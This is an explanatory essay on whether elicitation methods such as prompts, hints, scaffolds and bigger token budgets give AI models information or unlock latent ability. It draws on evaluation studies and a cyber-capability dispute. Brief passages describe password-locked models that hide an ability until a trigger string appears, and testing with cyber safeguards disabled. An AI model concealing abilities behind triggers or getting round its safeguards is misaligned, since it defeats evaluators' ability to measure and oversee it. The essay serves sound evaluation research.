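# Using human performance to judge whether an elicitation gives an AI model information or unlocks ability it already has

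## Why it matters where a model's improvement comes from

Elicitation is any attempt to get an AI model to show its full ability on a task during testing. Testers reword the prompt (the text a model receives), add examples, supply tools or train the model a little further, and small changes can affect a score a lot. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) tested OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on puzzles that list four names and ask for their last letters joined together. For Ada, Tom, Iris and Paul, the answer would be "amsl". The model got 0.2% of these puzzles right. When the researchers put "Let's think step by step" at the start of the answer, the model wrote out its working first and got 57.6% right.

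The added line contains no letters and no rule for joining them, and it is the same for every puzzle. An evaluator who sees the two scores will want to know whether the model could already do the task. Perhaps it could, and the first prompt failed to show it. Or perhaps the line gave the model something it lacked, even if only a hint about how to approach the task.

A check by Kojima and colleagues narrows this down a little. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems that take several steps, the same line raised the score from 17.7% to 78.7%. Replacing it with "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%, and a remark about a good restaurant nearby gave 17.5%, so simply adding text did not help. Eight worked solutions to other problems gave 93.0%. The source of that gain is harder to identify, because worked solutions both show how the arithmetic is done and get the model to write out its steps.

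### Latent ability and the kinds of intervention

An intervention is the specific thing a tester adds to or changes in a test, such as a phrase, a set of examples, a role or a tool. Latent ability is ability a model has but does not show when asked in the default way.

Anyone who claims to have found latent ability has to name the default they started from, because the default score can change a lot with the phrase used to collect the answer. In another task from Kojima and colleagues' paper, the model reads that several people flipped or did not flip a coin and answers whether it still shows heads. Without the step-by-step line, the model scored 12.8% when the researchers collected its answer with one closing phrase and 53.8% when they used a plainer one, "The answer is". These defaults are 41 points apart, but neither is good evidence that the model was keeping track of the coin, since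 random yes-or-no guessing would get about half right.

Testers usually default to zero-shot testing, in which the prompt contains no worked examples, only the four names and the instruction. They depart from this in four main ways.

- Few-shot prompting puts a handful of solved examples before the question, for instance two other lists of names, each followed by the correct string of letters.
- Chain-of-thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer, such as "Ada ends in a, Tom ends in m". A tester can ask for it in a line or demonstrate it in the examples.
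- Role framing tells the model who it is or whom to imitate: "You are an experienced proofreader."
- A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, retries, feedback or a division into steps. A simple one would let the model write a short program to pick out the letters, run the program, and return the result.

The step-by-step line is now mostly obsolete. Holtzman and Tan recount in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* that developers began training models to reason this way, starting with models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and that later models often reason at length without being asked. The argument over where a gain comes from has moved to larger interventions, where the stakes are higher.

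### Two costly errors

An evaluator can overstate a model's ability by crediting the model with something the evaluator supplied. A 2026 dispute over software security shows how easily this happens. That April, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that the model had found a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD and had, without human help, written an attack on the file server of another system, FreeBSD. The company restricted access to the model because of such abilities.

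In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort then tried small, cheap models on the same bugs. Fort founded AISLE, which has its own AI security product. Eight models were each given the faulty FreeBSD function, cut out of its file so none had to search for it, and a note that the crucial length value came from a network packet. All eight spotted the flaw, which lets an attacker write past the end of a block of memory.

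The prompt for the subtler OpenBSD bug gave more help. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by a former penetration tester, quotes a hint that told the models to think about how the code compares sequence numbers once those numbers pass their maximum and start again from zero. This comes close to describing the central flaw, yet only one of the eight models recovered the full bug. Anthropic, by contrast, essentially asked Mythos to find a vulnerability in the program. Fort disclosed all this and called the small models' results an upper bound on what they would manage in an unaided search. According to the essay, people who cited the work publicly often claimed much more than Fort had.

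Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) gives some idea of how much isolating the function helped. Semgrep, which makes code-scanning tools, ran each of five models eight times on the whole FreeBSD file and eight times on the faulty function alone. Claude Opus 4.6 never gave the right function as its main finding when it had the whole file, but did so in all eight runs when it had only the function. GPT-5.4 went from two runs to eight, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from none to eight. In seven of its whole-file runs, Opus did reach the right function after first reporting a different bug. It could not reliably choose the right function as its main finding, and isolating the function removed the need to choose.

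Giving a model one function and asking it to find a bug also suggests that the function has one. After a reader raised this point, Fort gave several of the models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, three times each. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 reported a vulnerability in the repaired code every time. Only GPT-OSS-120b judged both versions correctly in every run. So part of the perfect score on the faulty code came from a tendency to report bugs in whatever code the prompt contained.

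Fort reasonably replies that a well-built scaffold would isolate the suspicious function on its own. The Forum essay reports that AISLE later rediscovered the FreeBSD bug in roughly this way, with cheap models such as gpt-5.4-nano. If no human who knows the answer picks the function, the finding is a real achievement of the model and the scaffold together, though not of the model alone. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, takes a position between the two camps. It found that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities and that Mythos Preview was a clear jump in exploiting them, about seven months ahead of trend. It remained unclear how much better Mythos was at finding bugs on a fixed budget, because spending on the search had surged when Anthropic released it.

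Spending is also where the opposite error shows up most plainly. An evaluator can dismiss a real unlocking as "help" and so understate what users could get from the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, has measured what happens when an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, gets more tokens to spend. Tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write, and most tests cap them. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, about 8% of one set of cybersecurity tasks fell only once the budget reached 10 million tokens or more. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens moved the estimated time horizon of the strongest models from roughly 2 hours to 14. (The time horizon here is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time.)

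A larger token budget gives a model no information about the network under attack. It would be a serious mistake for a risk assessment to prefer the score at a lower cap on the grounds that 50 million tokens is unfair assistance, because an attacker can buy tokens too. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that a run at the 50-million limit costs around $10 on average, and the most expensive under $60. AISI gives the illustration of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, an increase that could move it past a threshold at which a developer or government would treat it as dangerous.

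To make long runs possible, AISI added a tool that condenses the record of earlier steps so that the model can keep track of them. As a result, even in this case AISI could not say precisely how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the model. Its comparison of models with the same type of scaffold does suggest that some models can use a large budget better than others. A larger budget does not always help, though. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget.

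A tester who accepts every gain from an intervention will overstate what models can do, but stripping out every intervention as a precaution will understate it.

### Why developers and governments care

Developers use these scores to decide whether to release a model and with what restrictions, and governments use them to judge how serious a risk is. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the government body AISI, says that without elicitation, testers may significantly underestimate what a model can do and what a skilled or malicious user could get out of it. AISI cites research estimating that elicitation techniques improve a model as much as five to twenty times more computing power in training would.

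AISI's methods include prompts that encourage a model to plan or split up a task, tools such as a command line, and setups in which several copies of a model criticise each other's work. AISI has also standardised how its teams run these experiments, and METR, an independent evaluator, has done the same with its own guidelines. AISI's checklist includes fixing a baseline before starting, running a pilot study, guarding against leaks of test data, and reporting both negative and positive results. AISI also hopes to use the results for forecasting, because abilities that take elaborate elicitation now may give an inexpensive preview of later models.

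AISI says these experiments aim to "unlock or enhance" a model's latent abilities. An evaluator might want to separate unlocking from enhancing, but for some purposes the distinction doesn't matter. AISI also uses elicitation to model particular kinds of attacker, who differ in technical skill, knowledge of the field and access to computing power. If the attacker is an expert, a prompt full of expert knowledge is a fair test of what that attacker could achieve. The same prompt would badly mislead an evaluator who wanted to know what a novice could do, or what the model would do on its own.

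Testers have to report the conditions of a test along with its result. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers a trial on a simulated company network with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, and AISI warns that the results do not reflect performance with those safeguards on, as in public deployment. Disabling the safeguards exposes ability that ordinary users would have trouble reaching, without giving the models any knowledge of the network. Testers want to measure that ability when they worry that somebody will find a way around the safeguards.

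The idea that models have abilities they don't show reached a wide audience in 2024 under the name "unhobbling". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the word in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that predicted very rapid progress. He argued that models learn a great deal in training but are hobbled in using it, and that fairly simple additions such as chain-of-thought, tools and scaffolds unlock the abilities they already have. *Situational Awareness* measured these gains, along with those from bigger computers and better algorithms, in units of equivalent computing power. Critics thought the conversion was guesswork, and Aschenbrenner conceded that unhobbling was hard to measure.

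Another problem with the word "unhobbling" is that it presumes the model already had the ability. But Aschenbrenner also compared GPT-4 to a smart new employee who had arrived five minutes earlier, and such a person mostly lacks information about the job. Giving a model the company's documents is different from giving it time to think, yet "unhobbling" covers both.

Holtzman and Tan make a broader case for taking gains from prompting seriously. They argue that few-shot learning and chain-of-thought were both discovered through prompting, and that it reveals abilities nobody had known to look for. On that view, a tester who dismisses such gains as tricks gives up one of the main ways to find out what a model can do. But a success under one prompt may reveal a much narrower ability than it seems to. In one of their examples, an early version of GPT-4 could decode a shift cipher, in which every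 letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, but had trouble encoding text in the same cipher.

Evaluators therefore need a way to tell, preferably before they publish the score, whether an intervention gave the model information or unlocked ability it already had. One rule of thumb, the human test, is to consider whether the same intervention would help a human do the task better. If it would, the intervention counts as adding information, and otherwise it counts as unlocking latent ability. Evaluators also need to know how reliable this rule is.

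## The human test stated exactly, and the two ways it can go wrong

The human test is a rule of thumb with no established author or standard wording. The quickest way to apply it is to imagine a person and guess how they would perform, but the full test is an experiment with four steps.

1. Fix the task, the default way of asking and the intervention. Test the model with and without the intervention. The difference in score is the model's gain.
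2. Give the same questions to two groups of people under the same conditions, except that only one group gets the intervention. The difference between the groups is the human gain. (A single group tested twice would remember the questions.)
3. If the model did not gain, stop, because there is nothing to classify.
4. If the model gained and the people gained too, classify the intervention as adding information. If the model gained and the people did not, classify it as unlocking latent ability.

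The result depends only on whether people gain, not on how much. If the model gains 40 points and people gain 2, the result is the same as if both had gained 40. Two small groups will differ a little by chance, so a tester has to decide beforehand how large a human gain must be to count.

The reasoning behind the rule assumes a person who can already do this kind of task but lacks the facts. For example, the hint about sequence numbers in the OpenBSD bug would help a security researcher who is good at reading code, because it is a fact about this program that she would otherwise have to find. Switching off a model's cyber safeguards, as AISI did, would do nothing for her. She already uses her full skill, so only a missing fact can raise her score. It seems to follow that any elicitation that raises her score must contain facts, and that one that helps the model but not her must work in some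 other way.

That argument holds only if her performance already shows all her skill, she lacks the facts, and she can take them in. Real people often fail one of these conditions. To see when this makes the test go wrong, we need a definition of information that does not depend on who benefits from it.

### Counting information in bits

The standard definition of information, from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, is a reduction in uncertainty. The answer to a yes-or-no question provides one bit of information when both answers are equally likely. Finding the right one of four equally likely options takes two such questions, the first to narrow the options to two and the second to decide between them. So a person who has no idea which of the four is right lacks two bits of information.

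The quantity that matters here is the mutual information between the intervention and the correct answers, given the questions. It is the uncertainty about the answers that remains after reading the questions, minus the uncertainty that remains after reading both the questions and the intervention. With $Z$ for the intervention, $A$ for the answers, $Q$ for the questions and $H$ for uncertainty in bits:

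$$I(Z; A \mid Q) = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, Z)$$

The phrase "given the questions" keeps a prompt from earning credit for repeating what the question already contains.

Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, and nothing in the questions favours any option. The answers then hold 200 bits of uncertainty, and a guesser gets 25 right on average. A full answer key removes all the uncertainty, so it carries 200 bits and raises the guesser's score to 100. A hint that strikes out two wrong options per question carries one bit per question, or 100 bits in all, and raises the guesser's average score to 50.

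If the tester chooses a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" in advance, without seeing the answers, it carries 0 bits of information about them, because it would have been the same whatever the answers were. If the tester instead tries 1,024 prompts on these questions, marks the results and keeps the best prompt, the answers influence the choice. That choice can carry at most 10 bits about the answers, because ten yes-or-no decisions are enough to pick one prompt out of 1,024 ($2^{10} = 1{,}024$).

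Ten bits can shift a score noticeably, even though it is small beside 200. If each of the 1,024 prompts only produced a different set of random guesses, the best set would typically get 39 or 40 right instead of 25. The extra 14 or 15 points would disappear on new questions. So the amount of information depends on how the tester arrived at the prompt as well as on its wording. The same sentence can carry 0 bits if the tester wrote it without using the test, and several bits if the tester kept it because it scored best.

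Daniel Filan built a contest around this point in *my unsupervised elicitation challenge* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 made mistakes on a fill-in-the-blanks exercise from a beginner's textbook of Ancient Greek that Filan could spot after a week of study. Somewhat specific hints got the model to correct itself, "but that only works because I know what to prompt for." He invited readers who knew no Greek to find a prompt that would work. He allowed them to supply every Greek textbook, but counted including the right answer as cheating, and mentioning how often people succeeded or feeding in wrong attempts as partly cheating. He also asked readers not to exploit his verdicts on earlier attempts, each of which could reveal up to one bit of information. One commenter reported a failed attempt that used about $100 of tokens, but by 19 April at least one eligible reader had succeeded.

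Filan's rules exclude item information, which narrows down the answer to a particular question. They permit task information, which describes the task as a whole, such as its rule, label convention or answer format. The rules also restrict what the prompter knows, whereas the human test concerns what a recipient could learn. A prompter who knows the answers can leak them unintentionally. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) compares this risk to Clever Hans, a horse that people believed could do arithmetic, and warns that someone who prompts a model repeatedly may steer it with subtle cues.

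### Information for a solver with limits

The question "What is 17 times 24?" already determines the answer, 408, so by Shannon's measure even an answer key would give 0 bits of information to a solver with unlimited computing power. People and models are uncertain about the answer only because their computing power is limited.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a solver limited to a given family of prediction methods. Uncertainty is the lowest average surprise that any method in the family can achieve, and usable information is the amount by which extra material lowers that uncertainty. If the family contains every possible method, the definition reduces to Shannon's. Their main example is an encrypted message, which holds as much information in Shannon's sense as the plain text, though most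 readers can predict nothing from it until someone decrypts it. Decryption creates usable information through calculation alone. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) extends this idea with a measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data.

Xu and colleagues show that material independent of the answers has zero usable information for every solver, however limited, and that a solver with a larger family of methods never has more uncertainty than one with a smaller family. A score can therefore rise because the solver received something informative or became able to do more with the same question. It can also rise because the solver switched from a poor method in its family to a better one, which fairly describes unlocking latent ability.

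The human test needs a version of the measure for solvers who already have the questions. *Conditional probing* (2021) provides one, which compares performance on a baseline plus new material with performance on the same baseline plus an uninformative constant.

### People improve without learning anything

A false positive occurs when the human test classifies an intervention as information because it raises people's scores, even though it carries 0 bits about the answers. For example, a blank sheet of paper contains no products, but it helps people multiply by letting them carry out longer calculations than they could in their head. Extra time helps in much the same way. A cash bonus or a reminder to concentrate brings people closer to what they could already do.

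The mistake matters for large interventions, such as AISI's larger token budget. People also do better on a long job when they have more time, so an evaluator who applied the human test literally would classify the larger budget as adding information about the task and wrongly discard the gain.

*Knowing is not enough; we must apply* (2026), an essay on getting agents to perform better at optimisation tasks, splits the performance of a run into efficiency, which is how much the agent gets from each further unit of its resource, and propensity, which is how much of the resource it uses. A bonus raises a person's propensity, and a scaffold that keeps an agent from stopping early raises a model's, but neither needs to provide any facts about the task.

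People also respond to wording that gives them no new information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) cites a well-known finding that patients are much more likely to consent to a treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, even though each rate can be calculated from the other. Consent decisions have no correct answer to score, but the finding undermines the assumption that only new information changes what people do.

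Showing that an intervention carries no information doesn't prove that the model already had the ability. A calculator, for example, carries 0 bits about answers nobody has looked up. It would help both a person and a model multiply, but the ability would come from the calculator. The human test doesn't cover this case because its only categories are "information" and "latent ability".

### Information that people cannot use

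A false negative occurs when an intervention carries information but people gain nothing from it. The simplest reason is that they already know it. Suppose a prompt explains that British dates put the day before the month. A British adult would learn nothing from this, but a model that had been assuming the American order may go from wrong to right on every ambiguous date. Under the human test, the whole gain would count as latent ability.

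People may also be unable to read the material. If the 200-bit answer key from the earlier example were written in a shift cipher, most people would get no use from it in a timed test. An early version of GPT-4 could decode such ciphers, so its score could rise to 100% while the human gain stayed at zero. A person with an hour to finish would have a similar problem with a 600-page manual, even though every page is readable.

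*Unnatural language processing* (2023) describes a search for prompts that get the language model OPT-1.3b to name the continent a place belongs to. The string "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" looks like gibberish, but when placed after the name, it worked better than sensible human wordings such as "belongs to the continent of". No person would do better at geography after reading it, so by the human test it unlocks knowledge that the model already had.

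That may be right, but the human result is poor evidence for it. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, studied methods that search for prompts of this kind, using one set of facts for the search and another for the test, which should keep test answers out of the prompt. They found that the two sets shared regularities that all the existing methods could exploit. For instance, if a third of the places in a collection were on one continent, a prompt that made the model favour that continent would score well without any knowledge of geography.

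One check is to try the prompt on an untrained model. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of this research, reports that some optimised prompts can retrieve facts even from models with randomly initialised weights. Those facts can't have come from the model. The survey concludes that it is still unclear whether optimised prompts score better because they add new knowledge.

A further difficulty is that the human test's verdict can depend on whether people can understand the prompt. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe et al., 2023) shows that many readable prompts have a counterpart that people cannot understand but that produces similar behaviour in a language model, and that these counterparts also work on other models. Suppose the readable prompt states a rule that people need for the task. People gain from it, so the test classifies it as information. They gain nothing from the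 counterpart because they cannot understand it, so the test classifies it as unlocking, even though the model behaves much the same with either prompt.

Frey and Ethayarajh measured usable information for machines and people on the same Etsy product listings. They had GPT-5-mini select or pass over each listing, then trained a smaller model to predict that choice with and without the listing's text. The text of listings created after ChatGPT's release carried 0.143 bits more about the choice than the text of earlier ones, out of a possible increase of 0.355. For human readers there was no clear change. The estimate was 0.015 bits lower for the later listings, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.044 to 0.014. The human figure relies on respondents' own estimates of how predictable their choices were. The study also concerns shopping decisions, which have no correct answer, and a before-and-after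 comparison cannot establish the cause. Still, the study is decent evidence that a text can become more informative to a model without becoming more informative to people.

The table below gives the four combinations of human result and information content for interventions that raise the model's score. Its last cell uses a password-locked model, which researchers have trained to show an ability only when the prompt contains a chosen string. They know the ability is latent because they hid it themselves.

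| | The intervention carries information about the answers | It carries none |
|---|---|---|
| **People gain** | Correct verdict of "information": a hint that strikes out two wrong options | False positive: extra time, paper, a cash bonus |
| **People do not gain** | False negative: a fact they already know, or an answer key in a cipher they cannot read | Correct verdict of "unlocking": the string that opens a password-locked model |

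### One bit that needs an ability to work on

A single gain can depend on both information and latent ability, although the table treats them as alternatives. Suppose someone can sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable without error, but has to answer "A" or "B" and doesn't know which letter means which. If they always use the same letter for favourable reviews, they are equally likely to get every review right or every review wrong, so their score averages 50%, the same as a guesser's.

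Adding the sentence "A means favourable" gives a perfect sorter one bit of information and raises their average score to 100%. One bit is enough because a perfect sorter could only have produced two answer sheets, however many reviews there are. A person who can't tell the reviews apart still averages 50% after reading the same sentence. With four categories, there would be 24 ways to match labels to meanings. A perfect sorter would average 25% without knowing the right match and would need about 4.6 bits to identify it, regardless of the number of items.

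The human test correctly classifies the sentence as information, because a human sorter gains from it. But an evaluator who then subtracted the gain as outside help would rate a perfect sorter as no better than chance. The 50-point gain required both the bit of information in the sentence and the model's latent ability to sort. Experiments that put wrong labels into few-shot examples are meant to measure how much models rely on this kind of bit.

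*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about training. Its measure, excess description length, tracks how much generally useful information a model absorbs during training. A model may be unsure which of a few abilities a task calls for. "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and a single example may settle which. In the paper's terms, the example elicits an ability by picking it out from the others.

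They also argue that one yes-or-no label can be worth many bits when it eliminates all but one of many possible rules. A lucky example can do this, but averaged over the possible outcomes, a yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit about the rule. In the review example, both counts come to one bit because there are only two conventions to decide between.

### Repairing the test

The most direct fix is to choose people who have the skill but lack the facts. A tester can check that they score near the top on practice questions that come with the relevant facts, and clearly worse on the real questions without the intervention. Both groups should get paper, ample time and the same pay, so that none of these can explain a difference between them.

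This repair removes many of the errors, but not those caused by material that people cannot read. The repaired test also gives the wrong result when skill alone is enough to answer the question. A competent adult with paper and plenty of time will get 17 times 24 right without help. An answer key would not improve their score, so the test would classify the key as unlocking latent ability. To correct this, the tester would have to restore the time pressure, which would bring back the false positives.

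Another repair needs no human participants. The tester writes a control prompt that keeps the form of the real one but removes, scrambles or falsifies its content. The change from the default score to the control score is the effect of form, such as added length or a generic request for care, and the further change to the real prompt's score is the effect of content. Kojima and colleagues' "Abrakadabra!" served as a rough control of this kind. It scored slightly below the default, so the large gain from the step-by-step line depended on what the line meant. But a phrase can affect the score through its meaning and still carry 0 bits of information about the answers, so the tester also needs to report how they chose the real prompt.

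*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more careful control. To find out why a reminder about illusory correlations shifted activity inside a model, the researchers compared it with a placeholder of about the same length. For tasks that compare two groups, the placeholder told the model only to consider both groups and give a clear, properly formatted choice with a brief explanation. It produced smaller or inconsistent shifts, so length and generic instruction could not explain the whole effect.

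A control can also undermine the obvious explanation for a result. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), a model that first read several candidate solutions to a problem did worse than one that solved the problem fresh. Much of the loss remained when the researchers substituted solutions to unrelated problems, at a similar length of roughly 18,700 tokens, which is evidence against blaming the content of the candidates. The difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant, but this does not show that they are equal. Text that a tester regards as padding can also influence a model's answers. Of the 192 wrong answers given under the control, 104 matched an answer to one of the unrelated problems.

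A content swap goes further by replacing true content with false content that looks just as plausible. *Form, Not Content?* (2026), a preregistered study of small models that repair their own code, includes both kinds of comparison. One version of the prompt keeps the layout but replaces the facts with a content-free block. Another contains genuine-looking error reports that belong to a different problem. Such controls can easily go wrong. In the pilot, the content-free version damaged the task itself, and the researchers had to amend it.

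If a model relies on an elicitation's content, making that content false should lower the model's score or shift its answers toward the false claims. If true and false content help equally, the gain came from something else, such as the format. The result is harder to interpret if the model recognises the false content and ignores it, because it might still have used the true version.

The swap works especially well on the review example. A perfect sorter who is given the false sentence "A means unfavourable" and believes it will score 0%. A guesser would still get about half the reviews right, and a perfect sorter who ignored the sentence and picked a convention at random would get them all wrong only half the time. Only a solver that can tell the reviews apart and uses the sentence would reliably score 0%.

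## Which human, and whether anyone has measured them

Evaluators nearly always imagine how an intervention would affect human performance instead of running the full experiment, which would cost far more. If each person answers one question and the intervention raises the share of correct answers from 75% to 85%, a tester would need about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

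Guessing how people respond to prompts may not be a reliable substitute for measuring it. When one team checked such a prediction against real people, an important part of it was wrong.

### People and models given the same prompts

In 2022, Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick reported that several language models did about as well with irrelevant or misleading instructions as with proper ones. They took this as a reason to doubt that models use instructions the way people do. Their argument assumed that people would do much worse with irrelevant or misleading instructions. Webson, Loo and colleagues tested that assumption in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023).

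The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether a sentence follows from a passage. The researchers used 22 prompts of four kinds.

- Instructive prompts asked for the inference, for example "Does this imply that" followed by the sentence.
- Misleading prompts asked for something else, such as whether the sentence was grammatical or whether the passage was in French.
- Irrelevant prompts put an unrelated remark between the two texts, such as a complaint about zoning in American cities.
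- Empty prompts contained only the two texts.

The researchers combined these with passages chosen to be easy, for a total of 194 items. Each participant answered one test item and then four control questions. With only one test item each, participants could not learn the task by practice. They were US crowdworkers, paid $0.50 plus $0.10 for each correct answer. Of the 597 responses, the researchers excluded 93 from people who rushed through all five questions in about half a minute or less.

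For the misleading prompts, the researchers picked passages on which the prompt's task and the inference task have opposite answers. In one item, the passage explains that a male rabbit is a buck and a female a doe, and the next sentence claims that a female rabbit is a buck. The prompt asks whether that sentence has many words in common with the passage. A solver who follows the prompt will answer yes, although the correct answer on inference is no. As with the false label in the film-review example, a score near zero on inference shows that the solver used the prompt's content.

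People mostly followed the misleading instructions. When the prompt asked whether the two texts had the same meaning, people scored 0 on inference. The models mostly judged the inference anyway, so T0++ and GPT-4 scored 1, and Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.6. Across all the misleading prompts, GPT-4 behaved more like people than the other models did, though its results varied widely between prompts.

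Surprisingly, people given irrelevant prompts did about as well as people given proper instructions. They ignored the stray remark and worked out what the researchers probably wanted, so behaviour that had looked like a failing peculiar to models is normal for people too. With a remark about the inflections of Middle English, people scored 0.79 and the four models scored between 0.67 and 0.83. Each model saw only 12 items with that prompt, so the models' range means 8 to 10 correct answers.

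All four models date from 2023 or earlier, so their disregard of misleading instructions is no guide to current systems. The human results are less dated, and they bear directly on the human test. People shown two texts and a choice of "yes" or "no" tend to assume that the question is about inference. An instruction that states this gives people little new information, but a model with a different default could learn from it exactly what the task is. As with the British dates, anyone applying the human test would then wrongly attribute the model's gain to latent ability.

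The verdict also depends on the comparison prompt. People did better with a proper instruction than with an empty prompt, but not noticeably better than with an irrelevant one. So the same instruction counts as giving information if the baseline is the empty prompt, but as unlocking ability if it is the irrelevant one. A likely reason is that the irrelevant prompts put the second sentence in quotation marks followed by a question mark, and the empty prompts did not.

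### What people learn along the way

Asking each person many questions saves money, but people then change how they read the instructions. Webson and colleagues saw this in a small pilot in which undergraduates answered 32 items in a row under the same instruction, for $15 plus $0.25 per correct answer. Eight of them were told after each item whether their answer was correct. This feedback always scored the answer as a judgement of inference, even if the instruction had asked for something else. Others received no feedback.

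Feedback made practically no difference under the irrelevant instruction, because people did well from the start. It made a large difference under an instruction to judge paraphrases. The participant who got no feedback judged paraphrases as told and scored poorly on inference, while another who got feedback soon worked out that the sentence only had to be correct given the passage and didn't have to cover all of its content.

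People who were told to judge grammar interpreted the task differently even when they received the same feedback. One worked out that the real question was "Is this statement true based on the context given in the paragraph", while another never settled on a single reading and did much worse. Some participants without feedback also drifted towards judging inference. One of them began to suspect that "maybe grammar also encompasses the validity of the statement" because nearly every sentence was grammatical.

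The pilot had too few participants to show how common each of these responses is. It does show that being told the right answers can help one person a great deal, another not at all and a third only after a delay. An evaluator who imagines how "a human" would respond has to pick one of these responses, and usually does so without noticing.

### Newer comparisons

Later studies have given people and models the same changes of wording. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (2025), Li, Papay and Klinger varied the instructions for sorting texts into categories. Both people and models changed their answers when given a different set of labels or a different label format. Typing errors and reversed label order affected people less than models.

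Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied models that grade other models' answers. They wrote several versions of each grading instruction that were meant to be equivalent, and gave the same versions to ten freelance annotators. They measured agreement across versions with a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The annotators reached 0.80. Models reached 0.89 when the researchers repeated an identical prompt, but only 0.40 on average when the wording changed. (The paper also gives a lower headline figure of 0.24.)

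These results partly support using the human test on rewordings. An equivalent rewording adds no new facts, and people's answers stay fairly steady under it, so the test would correctly count a model's gain from it as unlocking. However, the study measured agreement, but the human test needs accuracy. The annotators were also professionals whom the researchers had selected for their high success rates. Most of the models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, are no longer recent. A check with the newer GPT-5.1 compared its grades with GPT-4o's and didn't measure how steady GPT-5.1 is when the wording changes.

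The choice of questions also matters. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that models' answers generally vary more with the prompt on texts where human coders also disagree, though the pattern differs between models. Webson and colleagues deliberately used clear cases. An instruction that specifies how to treat borderline texts could help people much more on ambiguous cases, which could change the judgment about whether it gives a model information or unlocks ability it already has.

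### The person, the pay and the clock

The human gain from a hint can rise and then fall as expertise increases. For example, a novice who cannot read the code gains nothing from the hint about sequence numbers in the OpenBSD bug. A security researcher new to the program may gain a lot, while the engineer who repaired the bug gains nothing because she already knows it. A tester who measured only the novice or the engineer would classify the hint as unlocking, even though it is obviously item information.

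A different problem with crowdworkers is that some barely read the question. About 16% of the responses Webson and colleagues collected came from people who rushed. If that share of a sample answers at random, a true gain of 10 points shrinks to 8.4, and a tester with too few participants may miss it. Carelessness therefore makes a verdict of "unlocking" more likely. When the researchers put the rushed responses back in, scores for every kind of prompt moved towards 50%, although the main pattern remained.

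Even careful participants differ in how literally they take instructions. Only 238 of the 504 remaining people correctly answered both control questions about the tasks in the misleading prompts, and they followed misleading prompts even more closely than the rest. In another pilot, 29 people who had never taken part in language research appeared to follow instructions more closely than an unfiltered group of 67, perhaps because experienced crowdworkers had learned to guess what researchers were looking for. The researchers considered that comparison inconclusive.

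The effect of time is better established. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people answer two-choice questions about pictures. The picture stayed up either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as the participant liked. The question appeared either only after the picture or both before and after it, and every participant worked through all four combinations. The table gives the accuracy of the 100 online participants.

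| | Question only after the picture | Question before and after |
|---|---|---|
| **80 milliseconds** | 66.9% | 68.7% |
| **As long as they liked** | 75.8% | 81.0% |

If the early question is treated as an intervention, this is a human test with real people. The gain is about 2 points when people only glimpse the picture and about 5 when they can look properly. A tester who had decided to count only gains above 3 points would therefore reach opposite verdicts depending on the viewing time. The larger gain is also a false positive, because everyone has seen both the picture and the question by the time they answer. Seeing the question early gives people no extra information about the answer, but it helps them because they know where to look.

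The same conditions decide whether a model counts as better than people. Of the 20 models that Kang and colleagues tested, 13 outscored people who got only a glimpse and didn't see the question beforehand, but only 6 outscored people who had the question in advance and unlimited time. Readers of published results seldom learn which comparison they are looking at. In an audit of 101 papers introducing tests of this type, 52 had no human baseline, meaning a human score for comparison, and only one stated a time limit for its participants. The researchers note that this is a gap in documentation and doesn't prove the original studies were careless.

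Good baselines take a lot of skilled people's time. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR collected more than 800 attempts by skilled professionals, who spent 2,529 hours on them. Even so, for 21 of the 169 tasks, researchers could only estimate how long a person would need. These attempts measured people under one condition, whereas the human test requires a second group for every intervention. On the two sets with the longer tasks, the professionals succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. People who fail about half the time could improve a lot with more time or encouragement, so false positives are likely.

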